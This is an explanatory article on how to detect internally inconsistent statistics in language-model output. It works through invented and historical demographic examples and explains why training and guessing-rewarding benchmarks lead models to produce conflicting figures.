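# Internally inconsistent statistics in language model output, and how to catch them

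## Generated statistics and how they constrain one another

Internally inconsistent statistics are figures in one text that cannot all be true. People produce them through copying and arithmetic mistakes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce them too, usually in fluent prose where each number looks plausible. Readers can often find the conflict without knowing the true values, by doing some arithmetic and reading carefully to see what each figure measures.

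A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a short run of digits. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and adds it to the text. Training on huge amounts of text sets those probabilities, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare this to an autocomplete system in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Models write numbers the same way, and a number can take one step or several, depending on the model. A table in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists 99 as one token in Llama-3, two in Gemma and Qwen, and three in Mistral and Phi, which put a token for the space in front. A model that works digit by digit therefore picks the 6 in "62%" before it computes probabilities for the second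 digit.

The tokens also don't directly encode the size of a number. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, point out that a model has to learn from ordinary text how 153 differs from 154. Each new token depends on everything before it, so a model can make a later figure fit an earlier one, and strong models often do. But unless the model writes out the sum or calls a calculator, no step in the generation loop checks whether the figures add up.

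A hallucination is a false or unfounded statement that a model presents as fact. The lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) define it more narrowly as "false information that a language model outputs", and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds that the falsehood is plausible. Neither definition covers lucky guesses. In OpenAI's example, a model with no information about a person's birthday answers "September 10" and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A correct guess would still be unfounded, so the broader definition counts it as a hallucination. Hallucinations involve no intent, which is how *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) distinguishes them from human deception.

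Calling a claim false also requires a reference to check it against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is true of the world but contradicts the passage, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on which of the two the evaluator has chosen as the reference. Liu, Gangal and colleagues apply this test to one claim at a time, where a claim is a single statement that can be true or false. The number 62% alone is not a claim, but "in 2021, 62% of households in Eastmere owned their home" is, because it gives a population, a place and a date.

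### Four ways a figure can go wrong

Suppose the 2021 census of Eastmere, an invented town, counted 10,000 households, of which 6,200 owned their home and the other 3,800 rented. The true ownership rate is 62%.

A user asks a model for the rate without supplying any data, and the model answers 55%. This figure is false, but only someone with the census table, or a source that draws on it, can find that out.

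If a user pastes in a council report that gives 62% and asks for a summary, and the summary gives 55%, this is a source contradiction, and the checker needs only the report to catch it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company's quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected. The summary copies the revenue correctly but says the company exceeded expectations.

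A summary can contradict its source and still be true. If the council report had misprinted the 62% rate as 26%, a summary that gave 62% would be correct. A generated answer can also match its source and be false because the source was a poor choice. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated answer that appears with search results, cited an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

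Suppose instead that the model writes a whole page about Eastmere without a source. It puts home ownership at 62% in one paragraph and has 45% of households renting in a later one, for a total of 107%. A reader can detect this internal contradiction from the page alone. Here the 62% happens to be right, but a reader without the census can't tell whether the first figure is wrong, the second, or both. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on hallucination, similarly treats logical inconsistency as contradiction within a response, regardless of its factual accuracy.

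Finally, the user asks for Eastmere's rate in three fresh conversations and gets 62%, 55% and 70%. No single answer contradicts itself, so the user can detect the instability only by comparing the answers. At most one of the three can be right, and possibly none is. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of an OpenAI researcher, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge to support them and that are arbitrary or incompatible when the question is repeated.

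A figure can have one of these faults without the others. If a model writes "55% own, 45% rent" every time it is asked, and the true split is different, the figures are false even though they add up to 100% and don't change between answers.

Researchers have not kept the names for these faults distinct. The term "intrinsic hallucination" is especially confusing. Liu and colleagues trace a standard usage in which it means output that contradicts the source. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, begins with that meaning but then attributes the same errors to logical inconsistencies within the output, which can occur even without a source. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is clearer because it has separate categories for contradiction with the input and contradiction within the output. However, the model that Xu, Hu and colleagues trained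 to sort errors into their categories noticeably confused those two, so they may be hard to distinguish in practice as well as in definitions.

### When two figures are comparable

Two figures can contradict each other only if they share a population, place, date, unit and definition. A home ownership rate of 62% in 2021 does not conflict with one of 48% in 1981. Similarly, 62% of households can own their homes while 58% of residents live in owner-occupied homes, since renting households may be larger. Liu and colleagues want a checker to distinguish "likely true" from "true" when it extracts claims, and by the same reasoning "about 60%" does not contradict 62%.

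Real statistics can also look inconsistent, which makes them harder to judge. The US marriage rate for 2023 was 6.1 per 1,000 according to *Marriage and Divorce*, a page from the CDC, the federal public health agency, but 31.5 per 1,000 according to the National Center for Family & Marriage Research at Bowling Green State University (NCFMR, 2025). The second rate is about five times the first, though both are for the same country and year. A reader who saw both in a chatbot's answer would have good reason to suspect that the model had made one up.

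In fact both come from proper statistics, and they differ in whom they count. Westrick-Payne (2025), in *Refined Marriage Rate in the U.S.*, sets out the definitions:

- The crude marriage rate is the number of marriages per 1,000 people in the total population, which includes children and people who already have a spouse.
- The general marriage rate is the number of marriages per 1,000 people aged 15 and older.
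- The refined marriage rate leaves out men, children and wives: it is how many women married within the past year for every 1,000 women of 15 or over who are unmarried.

The 6.1 is a crude rate, measured against the whole population, and the 31.5 is a refined rate, measured against unmarried women only. The CDC's 2,041,926 marriages at 6.1 per 1,000 imply a population of about 335 million. NCFMR's 2,361,030 newly married women at 31.5 per 1,000 imply about 75 million unmarried women. The base of the crude rate is therefore about 4.5 times as large, which accounts for most of the gap between the two rates.

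The different denominators do not explain the whole gap, because 31.5 is 5.2 times 6.1. The rest comes from the numerators, because NCFMR has about 16% more women marrying than the CDC has marriages. Sampling error is too small to explain that, since NCFMR's margin of error on its rate is 0.43, or less than 2%. But the CDC figure is a provisional count of marriages in 2023, whereas NCFMR uses the American Community Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks people whether they married in the previous 12 months. Those months need not match the calendar year. So the figures are still not quite comparable after adjusting for the denominators, and the remaining 16% does not by itself prove an error in either.

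Statistics with the same name can have different definitions, even within one research centre. NCFMR gives the US refined marriage rate for 2024 as 32.9, while Westrick-Payne, writing for the same centre and using the same survey, gives it as 31.2. The higher figure covers men and women together, and the lower one covers only women. A checker that matched labels would wrongly report a contradiction. The problem is worse when generated text omits the definition. If a chatbot writes "31.5 marriages per 1,000" without saying per 1,000 of whom, the checker should mark an apparent conflict with 6.1 as "unknown".

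### Equations, bounds and logical rules

Comparable figures limit one another through constraints, which are relations that true figures must satisfy. Statistical offices, which check survey returns for mistakes, call these relations edit rules. *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (2026) describes an edit rule as a relationship that a valid record must satisfy.

Some constraints are equations. In Eastmere, owners plus renters equal all households (6,200 + 3,800 = 10,000). *The editing of statistical data* (De Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus, 2011) gives a business example, profit = turnover − total costs. Parts must add up to the whole only if they cover everyone and do not overlap. In a town where some households live rent-free with the owner's permission, 62% could own and 33% rent. Checks must also allow for rounding, since three equal shares, each rounded to 33%, add up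 to 99%.

Other constraints are bounds. A share of a population lies between 0 and 100%, so "107% of households" is wrong whatever else the text contains. Here too, the reader first needs to know what the percentage measures, because a percentage change can exceed 100%, as when rents rise by 150%.

Figures must also obey logical rules. A person cannot marry before birth, so a biography that says a woman was born in 1962 and married in 1958 contains an error, though each year is plausible on its own. Statistical offices use many similar rules that are less absolute. Statistics Canada's *3.4.3 Editing* gives the example of a person in the 0 to 14 age group who claims to be retired, and de Waal and colleagues mention a rule that anyone under 15 must be unmarried. The marriage rule depends on local law and custom, and it would reject true records from some countries and centuries.

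De Waal and colleagues distinguish hard rules, which every valid record must satisfy, from soft rules, which only pick out unlikely values. Their example of a soft rule flags a firm whose turnover per employee has grown more than tenfold in a year, which is suspicious but possible. Soft rules can likewise flag odd figures in generated statistics, but only hard rules can show that a set of figures cannot all be correct.

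The main attraction of these checks is that they don't require the census table. For many claims, no such table is available, or none exists. Liu and colleagues concede that open-domain question answering, where a user may ask about anything, has no single complete reference. Checking facts from a model's own memory has limits too. The detector that Xu and colleagues trained put 83% of its test samples in the right category overall, but it often passed factual errors as correct. On the two categories for wrongly recalled and wrongly inferred facts, it scored about 36 and 27 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. They attribute this to a lack of background knowledge, particularly in smaller models. Theirs had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger model would presumably do better, but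 it still couldn't recall a number that nobody had collected.

Checking an answer by asking the model the same question again also requires no reference. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold the answer when the same model judged its two responses inconsistent. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers for every model.

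When an internal check finds a broken rule that involves several figures, it is not immediately clear which of them is wrong, as de Waal and colleagues note. More figures can help. Suppose the page on Eastmere, which gives 62% owning and 45% renting, also says that 3,800 of 10,000 households rent. The 45% then conflicts with both of the other statements, which agree with each other. Changing it to 38% makes the page consistent, while keeping it means changing both of the others. The 45% is therefore the most likely mistake, though a model that got the ownership rate wrong and then calculated the number of renters from it would produce the same pattern.

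## How plausible marriage and mortality figures can be jointly impossible

Claims are jointly impossible when they cannot all be true together, even if each could be true alone. If a page says that 62% of Eastmere's households own their home and 45% rent, adding the two figures reveals the error, because they total 107%. Conflicts between population figures, such as ages at marriage, family sizes, death rates and growth rates, are usually harder to see because the figures have different units and need not add up to 100. But they describe the same people, so some of the figures limit what the others can be.

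The next three examples use invented figures of the kind a model might write about a past society, alongside real historical ranges.

### Too many early brides for the average

Suppose a model writes that in some past country, 80% of the women who ever married had done so by age 20, and that women's mean age at first marriage was 27. A reader who saw these figures a paragraph apart could easily accept both.

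The mean covers everyone who married, so a large group of early brides pulls it down. Let p be the share of brides who married by age L, and M the mean age for all of them. Then:

lowest possible mean age of the later brides = (M − p × L) / (1 − p)

With the invented figures, this is (27 − 0.8 × 20) / 0.2 = 11 / 0.2 = 55, so the remaining fifth of brides would have had to marry for the first time at 55 on average. This is a minimum, because the calculation assumes every early bride married at exactly 20, the latest age the claim allows. If the early brides averaged 18, the others would have to average 63. If "by age 20" includes women who married just before turning 21, the minimum only falls to 51.

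First marriages at 55 are arithmetically possible. The figures contradict each other only because very few women marry for the first time after 45, which most readers will know. If none did, the highest mean consistent with the 80% figure would be 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 45 = 25. The formula assumes only that both figures cover the same women and exclude remarriages.

Each figure is ordinary for some real population. *What age did people marry in the British past?* (Reid, 2024) reports that women's mean age at first marriage in England has been 24 or more since 1550, except for a few decades in the early 1800s and the baby boom of the 1950s and 1960s. Macmillan's history textbook *Late Marriage and Nuclear Families* gives 25 to 27 for western Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The statistical handbook *Sweden* gives an average of 26.9 for Swedish women in 1901–10, though that figure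 appears to cover all marriages, not just first ones.

Very early marriage is just as well documented. *Why was high family size in the British past so low?* (Reid, 2024) reports that in most South Asian countries women married before 20 until the 1980s, and only 1 or 2% were still unmarried at 50. The demographer John Hajnal drew the general contrast in 1965, and *European Marriage Patterns and their Implications* (2023) summarises his evidence. In the Asian and African countries he examined, only about a quarter of women were still single at ages 20 to 24, and 2 or 3% at 45 to 49.

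So the 27 and the 80% come from different marriage systems. Even when women in England and Wales married unusually early, the share of young brides was far below 80%. *Married by thirty?*, an article by Stripe from the UK's statistics office, reports that in the mid-1970s 28% of women had married by 20 and 77% by 25.

Changing either figure would make the two consistent. A mean marriage age of 27 would fit with 20% of brides marrying by age 20 if those brides averaged 19 and the others 29. With 80% marrying by age 20, the mean would be 18.8 if those brides averaged 17.5 and the others 24.

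Checking the arithmetic is safer than asking only whether a figure suits its region, because regional patterns have exceptions. Hajnal placed late marriage west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste, but Dennison and Ogilvie, in *Does the European Marriage Pattern Explain Economic Growth?*, collected 2,622 observations of women's age at first marriage from 39 European countries and found a less regular pattern. Women married late in Bohemia and Slovenia, and early in parts of France. A rule that rejected a mean of 27 for Bohemia might well reject a true figure, whereas 27 and 80% conflict in any country.

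### A level population that would have grown 400-fold

The next invented text contains five claims about a past country. Ninety-five percent of women married, and their average age at marriage was 18. Wives gave birth every three years until about age 40. Seventy percent of all girls born survived to the average age at which women had children. The population stayed level for two centuries.

The first four claims determine the net reproduction rate, which is the average number of daughters a newborn girl would bear at current birth and death rates. A rate of 1 means no growth. *Net reproduction rate*, a definition from the French statistics office INSEE, bases the rate on the number of daughters born to a fictional generation of 100 women who live under a single year's birth and death rates.

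With m for the share of women who marry, a for their age at marriage, i for the years between births and s for survival to the mean age of childbearing, the calculation has four steps:

1. A wife who gives birth every i years from marriage until 40 has (40 − a)/i children, here 22/3 = 7.33.
2. Only the share m of women marry, so the average over all women is 0.95 × 7.33 = 6.97.
3. About 0.488 of births are girls, which makes 3.40 daughters.
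4. A newborn girl has these daughters only if she lives long enough, so the last step multiplies by s: 0.7 × 3.40 = 2.38.

In one line:

net reproduction rate = m × (40 − a)/i × 0.488 × s

The last two factors come from a United Nations University table, which approximates the rate as children per woman × 0.488 × survival to 28. *Fertility in women of late reproductive age*, a medical review, supports the age of 40, reporting a median age at last birth of 40 to 41 in populations that don't limit their families.

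Each generation of women is therefore 2.38 times as large as the one before. Births spread evenly between ages 18 and 40 happen at an average age of 29, so a generation takes 29 years and annual growth is ln(2.38)/29, or 3.0%. Over 200 years, or 6.9 generations, the population would grow by a factor of 2.38^6.9, or about 395, which would take a country from one million people to nearly 400 million.

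The result doesn't depend much on the generation length of 29 years. Campop (2024), a Cambridge research group on population history, puts the average age at childbirth in England and Wales at almost 31 now and close to 26 in the 1960s, and adds that mothers were no younger in earlier periods, when fertility was even higher. A generation of 26 years would make the growth 3.3%, and one of 31 years 2.8%. Rounding doesn't remove the inconsistency either, because even if it had shifted every input in the direction that lowers the rate most, the rate would still be about 1.8.

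A population can grow by 3% a year for a few decades. Using a survey from between 1985 and 1992, the United Nations University lists Burundi with 6.54 children per woman and a life expectancy of 50. Its conversion table turns that life expectancy into a 0.73 survival rate to age 28. Its formula then gives a net reproduction rate of 2.33 and growth of 3.0% a year, close to the reported 3.2%. The invented country has nearly the same fertility and mortality as Burundi, but its population is constant.

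Each claim is again believable on its own. Marriage at 18 by almost all women resembles the South Asian pattern. Seven births per woman is high but not extreme for a population without birth control. The United Nations University cites a count of 70 such populations, with an average of 6.1 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The highest average Reid found documented for any community is 8.9, among the Hutterites, a North American religious sect. Little or no population growth was also normal. Reid notes that Britain's population grew slowly, if at all, for most of the pre-industrial period.

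A historian would query the survival figure first, because 70% survival to the age of 29 is too high for ancient Rome. *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part II*, a post on ACOUP, a blog about ancient and medieval history, uses a standard model of ancient mortality in which half of all children die by 10 and about 45% reach adulthood. Around 1800, more than a third of the world's children died before five, and in some countries perhaps half, according to Our World in Data (2018). The 70% figure would fit nineteenth-century Sweden better, since Our World in Data puts child mortality there at around one in four for much of the period.

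A reader can reject the text without settling the mortality question, though. Even with survival of 0.4 (a life expectancy of about 25), the net reproduction rate is 1.36, enough to multiply the population about eightfold in two centuries.

### Which changes bring the rate back to 1

Changing a single input means dividing the rate by 2.38. This takes a drastic change:

| Input | Invented text | Value needed if nothing else changes |
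|---|---|---|
| Women who marry | 95% | 40% |
| Age at marriage | 18 | 30.8 |
| Years between births | 3 | 7.1 |
| Girls who survive to the mean age of childbearing | 70% | 29% |

The five claims form what a later section calls a minimal conflicting set, because dropping any one of them makes the rest possible. But the values in the right-hand column are historically implausible. Survival of 29% implies a life expectancy below 20. If only 40% of women married, 60% never did, but in the English record that share peaked at 27%, among women born in the mid-seventeenth century. More than one of the model's figures is probably wrong, or the population was not level.

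Several smaller changes work much better. Suppose that 86.5% of women marry at 25, figures close to Reid's long-run averages for England, and that births are still three years apart. Campop puts English life expectancy between 1600 and 1800 at 35 to 40 years, and the lower end corresponds to survival of about 0.54. The formula then gives 4.3 children per woman and a net reproduction rate of 1.14, or growth of about 0.4% a year. If a quarter of women never marry, the net reproduction rate drops to 0.99.

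A population can also stay level with early marriage if more children die and births are further apart. If 95% of women marry, at age 18, survival is 0.4 and births are four years apart, women have an average of 5.2 children and the rate is 1.02.

ACOUP's *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IIIb* works through a similar problem with evidence from Roman Egypt. A woman who marries at 17 and has as many children as she can will have nine live births. Even if 55% of the children die, about four grow up, two of them girls. The population would then double every generation, which the historical evidence rules out.

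The post then makes the assumptions more realistic. Two years of breastfeeding after each birth delays the next conception and reduces nine births to about seven. But breastfeeding ends early when a baby dies, and a third of the babies die within a year, which raises the number to nearly eight. Allowing for women who die during their childbearing years lowers the average to 6.7, and marriage at 20 lowers it to 5.7, just under the 5.8 that the post gives for slow growth. As the post stresses, these figures rest on one model mother with regularly spaced pregnancies, so the decimals mean little. But they show that late marriage, spacing and adult deaths can together bring births down to the slow-growth level, though none of them would alone.

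Birth spacing also depended on more than biology. In *Malthus in the Bedroom*, Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf studied more than 15,000 English families between 1540 and 1850 and found that couples adjusted the timing of births to economic conditions and to their number of dependent children. A text that gave four years between births for such a population could therefore be right.

### How far to trust the formula

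The formula assumes that birth and death rates stay constant, that nobody moves in or out, that all births happen within marriage, and that every marriage lasts until the wife is 40. It ignores couples who can't have children, which makes the result too high. It puts the first birth a full interval after the wedding, which makes the result too low because many couples would have a child sooner. It uses survival to one age to represent survival through all the childbearing years.

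Demographers use formulas of the same shape. Inaba and Konishi (2025), in *A mathematical model of human population reproduction through marriage*, also assume a closed population in which only married women have children, though they allow for divorce, widowhood and remarriage. Their approximation is:

children per woman ≈ (share of women who ever marry / first marriages as a share of all marriages) × (u + v × mean age at marriage)

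The numbers u and v come from fitting a straight line to birth records. For Japan in 1995, u was 3.64 and v was −0.0815, so each year's delay in marrying meant about 0.08 fewer children per marriage. The invented population's formula, (40 − a)/3, is also a straight line, 13.3 − 0.33 × a, but it is much steeper because couples in that population don't limit their families. Inaba and Konishi report that straight lines also fit pre-war data from Japan and England.

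For 1995 their formula gives 1.48 children per woman, against 1.42 in Japan's official statistics. Its estimates are within 8% of the official rate for the years shown through 2010, but 12% too low in 2015 and about 14% too low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted behaviour. The cruder formula above has no fitted numbers and will often be less accurate. If it gives a net reproduction rate of 1.1 for a population described as constant in size, the difference is too small to show an inconsistency. The formula would have to be wrong by well over 100% to give 2.4 for such a population.

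### More weddings than the births can supply

The last invented text also describes a population of constant size. Life expectancy is 35, 45% of people born eventually marry, and the crude marriage rate is 12 a year per 1,000 people of all ages.

In a stationary population, births equal deaths every year and the death rate at each age stays the same. Its size is then the number of births per year times the average length of life. With a life expectancy of 35, 1,000 people must therefore have 1,000/35 = 28.6 births a year. If 45% of those born eventually marry, and nobody marries twice, then 12.9 people marry each year. Each wedding takes two of them, which makes 6.4 weddings:

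crude marriage rate = 1,000 / (2 × life expectancy) × share of people born who ever marry

With a life expectancy of 35, a marriage rate of 12 would require 84% of all people born to marry. But at that life expectancy, only about 54% of girls live to 28, according to the United Nations University's conversion table, and boys are unlikely to do much better. Even if everyone who reached 28 had married, the rate would be about 7.7, or slightly more if some people married and died before that age.

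The 45% is low compared with the marriage patterns above because it includes children who died. Among people who lived to 28, the figure is about 83%, which fits the estimate in *Reconsidering the drivers of population change* (Reid and Davenport, 2025) that a tenth to a quarter of English women never married. A life expectancy of 35 is also within the English range. A country with many young adults could have a marriage rate of 12, about twice the recent American rate.

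Mistakenly entering the 83% of adults into the formula in place of the share of all births would produce the 12 (11.9 before rounding). A text with this conflict may therefore contain a correct figure for adults that a person or model has used with the wrong denominator.

This formula assumes a stationary population, no migration and no remarriage. Steady growth introduces little error, because a growing population has more births per head but its brides and grooms come from smaller generations born decades earlier, and the two effects largely cancel.

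### Testing the escapes

When figures conflict with a formula, the figures may be wrong, or the formula may leave out something that was happening. Before calling a set of claims impossible, a checker has to ask whether any omission is large enough, and in the right direction, to explain the conflict.

Emigration could explain the level population if people left as fast as births exceeded deaths. But at 3% growth, that means a net loss of 30 people per 1,000 every year for two centuries. In the 1880s, England's decade of peak emigration, about six people per 1,000 left each year and three arrived, according to Reid and Davenport, so the invented country would need ten times England's net loss. 58% of each generation of girls would have to leave before having children. That is implausible for a country but might be possible for a village whose daughters go into service in a nearby town, so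 whether the figures can all be true depends on what place the text describes.

Migration also changes who is counted. Many young Swedes who had found no chance to marry emigrated, as the handbook *Sweden* points out, and this raised the married share among those who stayed. A claim that 95% of women married could likewise hold for the women who remained but not for the full group of girls born there. In a town that attracts young adults, a crude marriage rate of 12 would be unremarkable, because many of the people who marry there were born elsewhere. But migration would not explain the figures for early brides unless large numbers of women who had stayed single into their fifties moved to the country.

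Births outside marriage would make the growth problem worse, because the formula omits them and they would add to the 2.38. They could help explain the opposite case, when the formula gives a rate below 1 for a population that a text describes as growing. For historical England the adjustment would be small. According to Campop, many couples conceived a child before the wedding, but most of them married before the birth.

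Remarriage matters most for the wedding rate. If only 45% of people ever marry, they would have to marry an average of 1.87 times each to produce 12 weddings per 1,000, and 46% of all brides and grooms would have been married before. In Inaba and Konishi's model, the share of marriages in which the bride has married before equals the share of marriages that end in divorce or a spouse's death, times the share of women who then remarry. If those two shares were equal, each would have to be about 68%. These shares are high, but the Swedish handbook connects a steep fall in remarriage with the fall in mortality, so remarriage was probably more common in societies with high death rates than in Japan, where it made up about 18% of marriages in 2005. If the text doesn't rule out remarriage, a rate of 12 is very doubtful but not strictly impossible. A rate of 8 would need only 20% of brides and grooms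 to have married before, so a checker should let it pass.

The early brides could also have an innocent explanation if the text had dropped the word "first". If brides averaged 18.8 at first marriage and 40 at remarriage, and 39% of weddings were remarriages, the mean for all brides would be 27. Remarriage would not explain the level population, though, because it can only restore some of the births that a husband's death would have prevented, and the formula already counts those births.

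The death of a husband reduces births, and Reid lists it among the things that kept families small before the late nineteenth century. If 2% of husbands died each year and no widow remarried, women would average about 18 years of married life between ages 18 and 40 instead of 22, and the net reproduction rate would fall from 2.4 to 1.9. For the rate to fall to 1, about 9% of husbands would have to die each year. The formula already partly accounts for deaths in childbirth through s. ACOUP puts the risk at roughly 2% per birth, or just under 10% over five births, which would lower the rate a little further but nowhere near to 1.

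Figures that seem inconsistent are most likely to all be true if they come from different periods. In a country where people now marry later, 80% of older married women could have married by 20 while this year's brides average 27. England's population grew slowly until the 1750s, then rose from under 6 million to 30 million by 1900. A text that combined a level population from one century with births and deaths from another could therefore mislead even if every figure were accurate. This explanation fails if the text gives all the figures for the same two hundred years.

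Even figures for the same year may not be comparable, because some combine the behaviour of several generations. Hajnal's method for estimating the age at marriage from a census, which *Malthus Marriage and Multiplication* describes, uses the share of women still single at each age as if these shares were one generation's history. If marriage habits are changing, they don't match the history of any actual generation. Dennison and Ogilvie found no significant difference between marriage ages from this method and those from parish registers, so the choice of method is unlikely to explain a large gap in their European data.

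Yearly marriage rates can jump when couples catch up on postponed weddings. In Hungary, the total first marriage rate for women, which adds up one year's rates across all ages, rose from 0.39 in 2010 to 0.66 in 2016, according to Murinkó and Rohr in *Partnerships and Marriage*. They interpret the later figure as a 66% chance of marrying in a lifetime, but that holds only if the 2016 rates last. The same 69% increase would raise the invented country's wedding rate from 6.4 to almost 11, so a rate of 12 is much easier to believe in one exceptional year than in every year.

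Even careful work can contain figures that seem to conflict because they are defined differently. For England before about 1750, Reid and Davenport give around 7 children per married woman, a tenth to a quarter of women never marrying, and an average across all women that varied from less than 4 children to nearly 6. Multiplying 7 by the share who married gives 5.3 to 6.3, so an average below 4 looks impossible. The 7 is probably a rate for women who marry young and stay married throughout their childbearing years. Such rates are well above real family sizes. The United Nations University quotes estimates of 8.5 to 14.1 children for women who all marry at 15 and survive. If the English figure assumes marriage at 20, women who actually married at 25 or 26 would have had about 5 children, and the average for all women would be between 3.8 and 4.6.

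## Why language models produce figures that do not fit together

Language models, like historians, can mix up definitions, such as children per married woman and children per woman. Their training and the tests developers use to compare models also lead them to produce conflicting figures.

### Guessing at rare facts

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model so that the probabilities it gives to text match a huge collection of documents as closely as possible. A September 2025 preprint from OpenAI, which preceded the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues, proves that this goal leads to false statements even if every document is accurate. The proof starts with sorting statements into valid ones and errors, which is an easier task than writing.

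Any language model can sort a set of statements into valid ones and errors, where half are valid statements from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. A model that sorts badly has given false statements some of the probability that belongs to valid ones, so it will write some of those false statements. Apart from corrections that are usually small, the error rate in what the model writes is at least twice its error rate in sorting.

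A model can easily sort true statements from false ones when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Birthdays have no pattern, so the model can sort them only if it has learned the dates from its training text. The preprint uses a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many dates are missing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

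Statistics are easier to predict from general patterns than birthdays are, but harder than spelling. A model whose training data included no figure for home ownership in a small town can still infer that the rate is probably near the national one, so its guess will often be close but seldom exact.

The proof does not show that hallucinations are inevitable, because it assumes a model whose probabilities roughly match actual frequencies, which pretraining tends to produce. In an example from the preprint, a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums on a calculator and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would not meet the proof's assumption.

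Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, but most of their tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten widely used tests that the preprint examines give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

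The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, an error costs 9 points, so the same 10% guess now expects 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8. Guessing pays only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, where its own formula gives 3. A reader can find that conflict without any outside source.)

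All this explains why models write false figures, which is a slightly different problem from writing figures that conflict. In the preprint's theory, a page with one false figure and a page with three contradictory figures both count just as errors. Tests that grade one answer at a time also can't penalise a contradiction between two answers.

A single false figure can easily lead to a contradiction. Suppose a model wrongly guesses that 55% of Eastmere's households own their home, then correctly recalls from its training text that 38% rent. The two figures account for only 93% of households. To be consistent with its guess, the model would have to write that 45% rent, which is false. A model that recalls more figures correctly could therefore contradict itself more often than one that guesses every figure and makes the guesses fit.

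### Two good sources, one bad page

Conflicts can also arise when a model guesses nothing and takes every figure from a reliable source. Suppose its training text includes two traditions of writing about past societies, which describe the two nearly constant populations from the previous section:

| | Late-marriage tradition | Early-marriage tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Women who marry | 75% | 95% |
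| Age at marriage | 25 | 18 |
| Years between births | 3 | 4 |
| Girls who survive to the mean age of childbearing | 54% | 40% |
| Net reproduction rate | 0.99 | 1.02 |

If a model draws each of the four inputs from either tradition with equal chance, the first can come from anywhere, and each of the other three has a 1 in 2 chance of matching it. For k figures, the chance that all come from one tradition is:

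(1/2)^(k − 1) = 2^(1 − k)

For four figures this is 1/8, and for ten it is 1/512.

Some mixtures are still consistent with a constant population, though. The four inputs can combine in 16 ways, 2 pure and 14 mixed. Four of the mixtures give a reproduction rate within 10% of 1, which is too close to count as a conflict. The other ten range from 0.55 to 1.84, so the chance of a clear conflict is 10/16, or about 63%, rather than 7/8. The mixture with the highest rate combines early, near-universal marriage with the shorter birth interval and the better survival of the late-marriage tradition. A population with those inputs would grow about 66-fold in two centuries.

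Checking one figure at a time would reveal nothing wrong with this model, because it gives the age at marriage as 18 half the time and 25 the other half, in the same proportions as its sources. It has the right marginal distributions, which describe how each quantity varies by itself, but the wrong joint distribution, which describes how the quantities vary together.

If each later figure comes from the same tradition as the one before it with probability c, the chance that a page of k figures is unmixed is c^(k − 1). When c is 95%, 86% of four-figure pages are unmixed, but only 63% of ten-figure pages are. When c is 100%, all pages are unmixed. All of these models have the same marginal distributions, so testing single figures cannot distinguish the worst model from the best.

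Researchers who use language models to imitate survey respondents have run into the same problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of such imitations, includes a baseline that draws the answer to each question separately from the real distribution for that question. This baseline scores best on the distribution of answers and worst on the correlations between answers to different questions. Language models can show a similar gap. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) studies experiments in which people choose between profiles that differ in several attributes. The models imitated people's preferences for single attributes fairly well, but did not consistently reproduce the combinations that people chose.

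### The chain-rule reply

Some explanations blame the way models write. A model that produces one token at a time, the argument goes, cannot see the whole page, so it can't keep the page consistent. But by the chain rule of probability, the joint probability of any set of figures is a product of steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(xₖ given x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

As *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) notes, this holds for any joint distribution. That includes one that gives every impossible page a probability of zero. After writing that 62% of Eastmere's households own their home and the rest rent, a model with the right conditional probabilities would write 38% for renters every time. It would never need to look ahead or revise, because it would never write a figure that made a consistent continuation impossible. OpenAI's preprint similarly argues that, from a statistical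 standpoint, producing one word at a time matters no more for hallucinations in a model than it does for errors in a person's speech.

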